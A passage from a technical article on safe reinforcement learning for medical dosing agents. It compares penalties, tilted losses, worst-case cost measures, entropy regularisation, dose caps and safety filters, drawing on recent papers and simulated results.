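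When an agent learns from records, the cost of a new policy is often an estimate. The designer can measure directly from the records how far a recommendation departs from the patient's current dose, but needs a model to predict episodes of low blood pressure under the agent's own treatment. If the limit is 25 and the model predicts a cost of 20 when the truth is 40, a multiplier drifts towards zero and a penalty on the excess disappears, while a fixed weight on all cost continues to apply. *OSIL* (2026), on learning safe behaviour from recorded data with an estimated cost, reports that an adaptive weight gave lower-cost policies than a fixed one on a simulated task, although the results were sensitive to its setting. For a dosing agent, the designer should set the training limit well below the level the hospital would tolerate, to leave room for errors in the estimate.

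## What a penalty guarantees about rare and worst-case actions

A penalty on sudden dose changes gives a designer a reason to expect fewer of them. To conclude that the agent's doses are safe, the designer also has to assume that:

1. the penalty measures the hazard;
2. training responds to the penalty;
3. the weight outweighs whatever the agent gains from a hazardous action;
4. a lower average penalty means fewer severe cases;
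5. the patients in use resemble the patients in training.

Any one of these can fail while the other four hold.

### Measuring the hazard and responding to it

The sepsis penalty does not apply to a rise from 0.04 to 0.786, which falls just below its threshold, so it does not fully measure the hazard it was meant to prevent. A headline figure can hide such gaps. In *FAITH*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated humanoid robot to keep clear of protected areas, such as the space around a person. They measure harm by how far any part of the robot enters the area. By this measure the robot was safe in 99.95% of walking trials, but the measure counts a fall outside the area as safe and leaves out how hard the robot hits anything. It may be the right measure for protecting bystanders, but it would be the wrong one for protecting the robot.

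Training can also fail to respond to a penalty that measures the right thing. The sepsis penalty, as printed, has this problem for every jump, because its gradient is zero. A smoothness penalty can have it for large jumps only. Kobayashi and Yamanaka found this fault in L2C2, the penalty that compares a policy's actions in nearby states. The original version measures the difference between two action distributions with the Hellinger distance, which cannot exceed 1. For two normal distributions with the same spread, whose averages lie d standard deviations apart, the squared distance is

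$$1-e^{-d^2/8}$$

For two Gaussian action distributions with unit variance and means a distance d apart, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − exp(−d²/8). At d = 1 its slope is 0.22, so using it as a penalty gives training a clear gradient towards bringing the two actions closer together. At d = 10 the slope is only 0.00001, because the penalty is almost at its maximum and a small reduction in d hardly lowers it. The KL divergence between the same distributions is d²/2, with slopes of 1 and 10, so its gradient grows with the distance between the actions.

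### A weight that is large enough

*Safe Value Functions* proves that raising the penalty for reaching a failure state above the minimum size does not make the best policy any worse. However, the minimum is often impossible to compute, so designers have to find a sufficient weight by experiment.

Safety can change abruptly with the weight on a penalty. Zhang and colleagues' system includes a network that corrects unsafe actions, and a weight sets how much predicted harm counts against the size of the correction. They tested it on an object that accelerates along a line and earns the most reward outside the range it must stay in. At the chosen weight, every run that could be safe was safe. Doubling the weight kept all of these runs safe but lowered the return slightly. Half the chosen weight kept 99.99% of them safe, and a quarter kept 0.01% safe. A designer who had tried only the full and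 half weights would have had no warning of that drop.

### Why a lower average can hide a worse policy

Suppose one controller changes the dose by 0.1 at every step, and another keeps it constant except for a jump of 0.786 once in every 100 steps. The first has a mean squared change of 0.01, and the second has 0.786²/100, or about 0.006. The second controller therefore gets the lower average penalty, even though it makes the jump that Jia and colleagues wanted to prevent.

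A *tilted loss* can reverse this order. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2021), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, study the general form, which replaces the average of N losses f with

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{t f_i}\Big)$$

As t approaches 0 this becomes the ordinary average, and as t grows it approaches the largest single loss.

| | Average | Tilted, t = 1 | Tilted, t = 10 | Largest |
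|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes of 0.1 at every step | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| One jump of 0.786 in 100 steps | 0.006 | 0.009 | 0.176 | 0.618 |

The order reverses at a t of about 1.5 because training weights each step in proportion to $e^{tf}$. At t = 10, the single jump receives 83% of the total weight, compared with 1% under the ordinary average.

The right t, like the penalty weight λ, depends on the units. Li and colleagues also show that a positive t magnifies outliers, whether or not they matter. If the penalty uses recorded doses, one typing error in a patient's record could dominate an update.

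A tilted loss also cannot respond to a jump that is missing from the data. If a jump occurs once in 10,000 steps, about 2.5% of random batches of 256 steps contain one. *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) address this with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to moderately bad outcomes and extends it to worse ones. This makes better use of the data, but the extrapolation can be wrong if the worst outcomes have a different cause from the moderately bad ones.

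### L2C2-v2: smoothing the worst cases first

Kobayashi and Yamanaka used a tilted loss in L2C2-v2, their redesign of L2C2. They argue that the original code averaged over all states and so kept smoothing those that were already smooth, although the theory behind L2C2 concerns the largest difference.

The code also penalised closer states only slightly more than distant ones, because it measured the distance between two states by the feature that differed most. When there are many features, at least one nearly always differs by close to the maximum possible amount. With 38 features, as in Sun and Tang's sepsis data, the measured distance would average 97% of the maximum, and almost every comparison would receive a weight close to the minimum.

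L2C2-v2 makes three changes:

- It raises the distance to a power that grows with the number of features. At the paper's settings, the average weight is then roughly ten times the minimum.
- It replaces the Hellinger distance with a form of the KL divergence.
- It replaces the average with a tilted loss, setting t to 1 divided by the batch's average penalty. A comparison with four times the average penalty then counts about 20 times as much as an average one.

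Kobayashi and Yamanaka tested L2C2-v2 on three simulated tasks with two training algorithms, using 20 random starts for each combination and slight sensor noise. It made actions smoother than training without a penalty did in all six combinations, and it raised the return in five. The original L2C2 barely smoothed actions at all. Adding any one of the three changes to the original did not improve it much, and removing any one from the new version made it markedly worse, though the new weighting mattered least. On a fourth task, which rewarded a four-legged robot for speed, stronger smoothing lowered the return.

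The smoothness figures are averages over an episode. Kobayashi and Yamanaka do not report the largest change or how often large changes occurred. The benchmarks therefore show that L2C2-v2 lowers average abruptness, but not that it removes rare jumps, which is what the tilted loss was meant to do.

They also trained a controller in simulation for a real four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. The robot received six velocity commands: forwards, backwards, to each side and turning each way. Each command lasted 1.5 seconds, followed by a half-second pause. Over ten trials, L2C2-v2 followed the commands about as accurately as a controller without the penalty, but it moved the joints more smoothly, used less energy and had gentler landings. It learned more slowly, and after 8,000 of the 20,000 training rounds it tracked commands less accurately than the other controllers.

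The team then removed the pauses and doubled the sideways speed. The robot without the penalty fell over, and the one with L2C2-v2 stayed up. This test is the closest to a rare, severe event, but the paper provides only a video of it, without the number of trials or the rate of falls.

### Measuring the worst 10%

Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, ran each trained agent for 100 episodes and averaged the cost of the ten worst episodes, a measure called *conditional value at risk*. The table shows agents whose average cost met the limit of 25 per episode.

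| Task and method | Average cost | Average of the worst 10% | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a goal among hazards, CPO | 19 | 139 | 2.9 |
| Pushing a box among hazards, OQ-SAC | 20 | 204 | −0.1 |
| Pushing a box among hazards, multiplier | 8 | 76 | 0.0 |
| Two-legged walking, OQ-SAC | 2.4 | 10.7 | 1,617 |
| Four-legged walking, multiplier | 2.9 | 6.1 | 2,909 |

OQ-SAC, Tetteh and Fleming's adaptation of an earlier method, penalises the predicted cost of bad outcomes instead of the average cost. On the navigation tasks, agents that met the limit on average still exceeded it several times over in their worst episodes and achieved almost nothing at the task.

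Stricter penalties, even those aimed at the worst cases, were not enough to control worst-case costs on the navigation tasks. On the goal-reaching task, Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds of method, including multipliers that respond to the worst recent episodes. As the penalties grew stronger, the return fell towards zero while the worst-10% cost stayed above about 130. On two locomotion tasks, a penalty aimed at the worst cases was unnecessary, because even a version of OQ-SAC that penalised only average cost kept the worst episodes within the limit.

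Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the worst cases can be controlled when the agent can often be safe and successful in the same episode. On one navigation task, only 7% of OQ-SAC's episodes were safe. Their explanation is plausible but not established, because every success came from locomotion tasks and every failure from navigation tasks, which differ in many other ways. If it is right, a stronger penalty on dose jumps will work well for patients who can do without them, but will mostly take away treatment from patients who can't.

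Even the worst 10% is a coarse measure of rare events. If no jump occurs in 100 independent episodes, the true rate could still be about 3%. To be 95% confident that fewer than one patient in 1,000 will have a jump, a hospital would have to observe about 3,000 patients without seeing one.

### Patients unlike those in training

Such a test also gives little information about other kinds of patients. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight constrained-learning algorithms to recommend insulin and meals for simulated diabetes patients. They trained each policy on one patient from a given age group and type of diabetes, then tested it on unseen patients.

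For seven of the eight algorithms, the share of time that blood glucose stayed in the target range fell by 8 to 13 percentage points, from 83–89% to 74–78%. An index of clinical risk also rose above the researchers' safety limit for all seven. The eighth algorithm managed only 37% on its own training patient, so its score had little room to fall. Training on a single patient makes this a severe test, and a more varied training group would probably have narrowed the gap. But the method applied its constraints only to the training patient.

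Smoothness penalties have the same limitation. They compare actions only in or near states that came up in training. An unusual patient can take the policy into states where the penalty never compared the doses given for similar readings.

### Entropy regularisation with a failure penalty

*Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about individual unsafe actions instead of average cost. It combines entropy regularisation with a penalty p for failure, in a setting with finitely many states and actions and deterministic outcomes. An action is unsafe if it leads from a state where failure is still avoidable to one where it is not.

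The theorem guarantees that, for any entropy weight λ (the temperature, α, in the paper) and any probability δ above zero, any sufficiently large penalty makes the optimal policy give each unsafe action a probability of at most δ. A large enough penalty also brings that policy as close as the designer likes to the best entropy-regularised policy that never takes an unsafe action.

Suppose an agent chooses between one safe dose and one unsafe dose, which would earn 2 points more but incurs the penalty at once. The odds of the unsafe dose are

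$$e^{(2-p)/\lambda}$$

Reducing the penalised action's probability to 0.001 requires a penalty of 8.9 when the entropy weight λ is 1, and 15.8 when λ is 2. A designer who raises λ therefore has to raise the penalty too, or the policy becomes less safe.

No finite penalty reduces the probability of the unsafe dose to zero, and the risk grows with repeated choices. An agent that faced this choice every four hours for a week would have about a 4% chance of giving the unsafe dose at least once. The remedy is to use only the policy's most probable action after training, which Massiani and colleagues prove is safe once the penalty is large enough (above 2 in the example).

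The entropy term also moves the policy away from danger. Next to a cliff, where one of four moves is unsafe, a safe policy can vary among only three moves. Further away it can use all four, so the entropy term rewards keeping a distance. In the sepsis example with a uniform reference, entropy regularisation made top doses more common. The effect is different in the cliff example because the failure penalty lowers the value of states with few safe options.

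The evidence on disturbances comes from experiments, as the theorem does not cover them. In one, the reward encouraged the agent to lean a pendulum at 40 degrees, further than its motor could hold, and the agent lost 90 points if the pendulum fell past 90 degrees. Agents trained with more entropy kept the pendulum closer to upright. They also withstood stronger random errors in their actions, although training had included none. With more entropy, Hopper, the one-legged robot, also became more robust to such errors but moved more slowly, and at high entropy weights some agents learned to stand still.

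This kind of robustness would help if a hospital infusion pump delivered slightly more or less than the agent ordered, but not necessarily if a patient reacted to the drug in an unfamiliar way. The theorem also assumes that training finds the optimal policy.

### Robustness to a wrong reward

Regularisation can also protect against some errors in the reward. Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021), in *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, prove that the best policy under a regularised objective is also a best policy for a different, worst-case reward. They imagine an opponent who changes the reward from r to r′ in order to hurt the agent, but pays a price for each change. The type of regularisation determines the price. For entropy with weight λ (ε in the paper), it is

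$$\lambda\Big(\text{average over actions of } e^{(r-r')/\lambda}-1\Big)$$

in the state where this is largest. It follows from the proof that the policy's average reward per step under r′ is at least its regularised score under r, minus the price.

For five dose levels, these are the prices of lowering the reward of one dose and leaving the others alone:

| Fall in the dose's reward | Price at λ = 1 | Price at λ = 2 |
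|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 4,405 | 59 |

A fall of 3 points in one dose's reward cannot lower the average reward by more than 3, so a guarantee with a deduction of 3.8 is of no use. At λ = 2 the deduction is 1.4, which makes the guarantee somewhat useful, but the regularised score it starts from is lower because the policy is more random. Neither weight protects against a dose overrated by 10 points, like the one in the KL example. The guarantee covers only modest errors in the reward, and it assumes that patients respond to treatment exactly as they did in training.

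Husain and colleagues trained agents on a pendulum and a running robot with rewards that made poor states look better than they were, then tested them on the true reward. Some entropy regularisation improved the results on both tasks, but too much made them worse.

### Limiting each change in dose

A designer who needs certainty about the size of dose changes can restrict the available actions instead of adding a penalty. *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2025) does this for norepinephrine in septic shock. Its stepwise agent chooses a change from the current dose, in multiples of 0.05 and up to a cap of 0.1 or 0.2. The agent's state includes the current dose, and a mask removes changes that would take the dose above 0.5 or below the permitted minimum. With a cap of 0.1, the agent cannot recommend a jump of 0.786, however badly training goes.

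The tighter cap should reduce the agent's performance, since it leaves the agent fewer options. Zou and colleagues estimated how much higher the average Q-value was for the agent's choices than for the clinicians'. They did this for several weights on the conservative penalty, which lowers the Q-values of untested actions.

| Conservative weight | Gain with cap 0.1 | Gain with cap 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
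| 0 | 0.103 | 0.511 |
| 0.0001 | 0.136 | 0.143 |
| 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.130 |
| 0.01 | 0.114 | 0.254 |

The looser cap looks five times better without the conservative penalty and almost the same with a slight one, so overestimated Q-values probably inflate the figure of 0.511. Without the penalty, the two models also give very different average values for the clinicians' own choices, 3.51 with the looser cap and −0.06 with the tighter one, although the reward is the same. These figures cannot show whether patients do worse under the tighter cap, and Zou and colleagues left the stepwise agents out of their fuller evaluation.

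A cap on one drug does not restrict another, and the agent could also switch vasopressin, a second vasopressor, on or off at any step. The version of the agent with the highest estimated gain recommended vasopressin 97% of the time, compared with 39% for clinicians.

A *rate limit* applies the same kind of cap to the output of an ordinary policy. Its effect depends on how often the agent acts. With a limit of 0.1 per decision, the agent needs eight changes to go from 0 to 0.786. If it decides every four hours, the last change comes 28 hours after the first, which is far too slow for a collapsing patient. If it decides every 15 minutes, the rise takes under two hours. A rate limit also doesn't stop the agent from reaching an extreme dose gradually. Controller B from the first section, which climbs to 1.05 in steps of 0.15, would comply with a limit of 0.15.

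### Filters that correct unsafe actions

A *safety filter* checks each proposed action and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the nearest safe action. If the agent proposes a dose of 0.786 and the highest safe dose is 0.45, the patient gets 0.45. Unlike a fixed cap, the filter can allow a large change when the patient's state requires one.

In principle, filtering an agent's actions for safety does not reduce its performance. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, with enough training, an agent that ignores safety during training but has every action filtered performs as well as one that takes the safety constraints into account. The result requires a perfect filter, which blocks every action that would make failure unavoidable and leaves all others unchanged.

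Real filters are imperfect. Zhang and colleagues' filter uses a learned safety critic to estimate the worst future harm after an action, rather than the average, and a second network to make the smallest correction that passes the critic's check. In simulated walking, the humanoid stayed out of protected areas in 99.95% of 4,096 trials, up from 80.4% without a filter, and kept 97% of its return. About two trials still failed, and the filter has no formal guarantee because its critic is learned. The tests on a real robot were demonstrations without statistics.

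The agent also has to train with the filter in place. When Zhang and colleagues added the filter only after training on a simulated driving task, the return fell from 19.2 to 9.0 and the share of safe runs from 100% to 98.4%. A rate limit added to a finished dosing policy could have a similar effect.

For the diabetes agents, Kwon and colleagues used a filter that predicts each patient's glucose over the next two hours and makes an action less likely if the predicted glucose is too low or too high. For patients with type 2 diabetes and an insulin pump, the filter raised time in range by about 14 percentage points for the two algorithms that gained most. For those without a pump, three algorithms gained 1 to 4 points, but their patients' glucose became more variable.

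Kwon and colleagues also give a probabilistic guarantee. The filter acts when predicted glucose falls below 80, while the clinical limit is 70. If the model rarely overestimates glucose by more than 10 at any point in those two hours, an action that passes the filter will rarely take the patient below 70. The model's average error is 2.8, but the guarantee depends on how often its worst error exceeds 10, which can't be determined from the average. The filter also lowers the probability of a risky action rather than blocking it, and it stops checking predictions when glucose is between 60 and 80 because it tended to overreact to noise in that range.

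A simpler filter with fixed rules often did worse than no filter. It responded to high glucose with a large insulin dose, which pushed glucose too low, and then recommended food, which raised it again. A filter can therefore create the swings that a smoothness penalty is meant to remove. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, likewise warns that a system needs rules for returning control to the policy without switching back and forth too often.

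### When no safe action exists

A filter that searches for the nearest safe action cannot find one when every action is unsafe. According to *Physical AI*, this can happen near the edge of the safe region, so the system needs a fallback as well as up-to-date measurements of its state.

Combining safeguards can cause the same problem. Suppose a patient's current dose is 0.2, a filter requires at least 0.5 because blood pressure is collapsing, and a rate limit caps the next dose at 0.3. No dose satisfies both rules, so the designer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

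Zhang and colleagues train their filter to minimise

$$(a-a_{\text{proposed}})^2+\lambda\max\big(0,\;H(s,a)+m\big)$$

where H is the predicted worst harm, which is positive when the robot will enter a protected area, and m is a safety margin. If no action is acceptable, the second term is positive for all of them, and a large λ makes the filter choose an action close to the least harmful one. Changing the proposed action can add at most D² to the first term, where D is the width of the action range. The predicted harm is therefore at most D²/λ above the minimum. For doses between 0 and 1 and a weight of 100, that is 0.01.

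In one test, a simulated humanoid was pushed near a protected area, sometimes too hard for it to stay both upright and clear of the area. The robot learned to fall away from the area, although no reward specified that direction. It avoided the area in 85.5% of trials, compared with 21.5% without a filter and 84.5% with the best conventional filter. In the trials where every method failed, it entered the area less deeply on average (0.153, compared with 0.165 for the next best method), but the results varied too much between trials for this difference to mean much.

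The least harmful action may be sudden and extreme. In the test with the object on a line, the filter responded to unavoidable violations by braking as hard as possible, which a strong smoothness penalty or a rate limit would have discouraged or prevented. An advisory dosing system can instead withhold its recommendation and call a doctor, if one can reach the patient in time.
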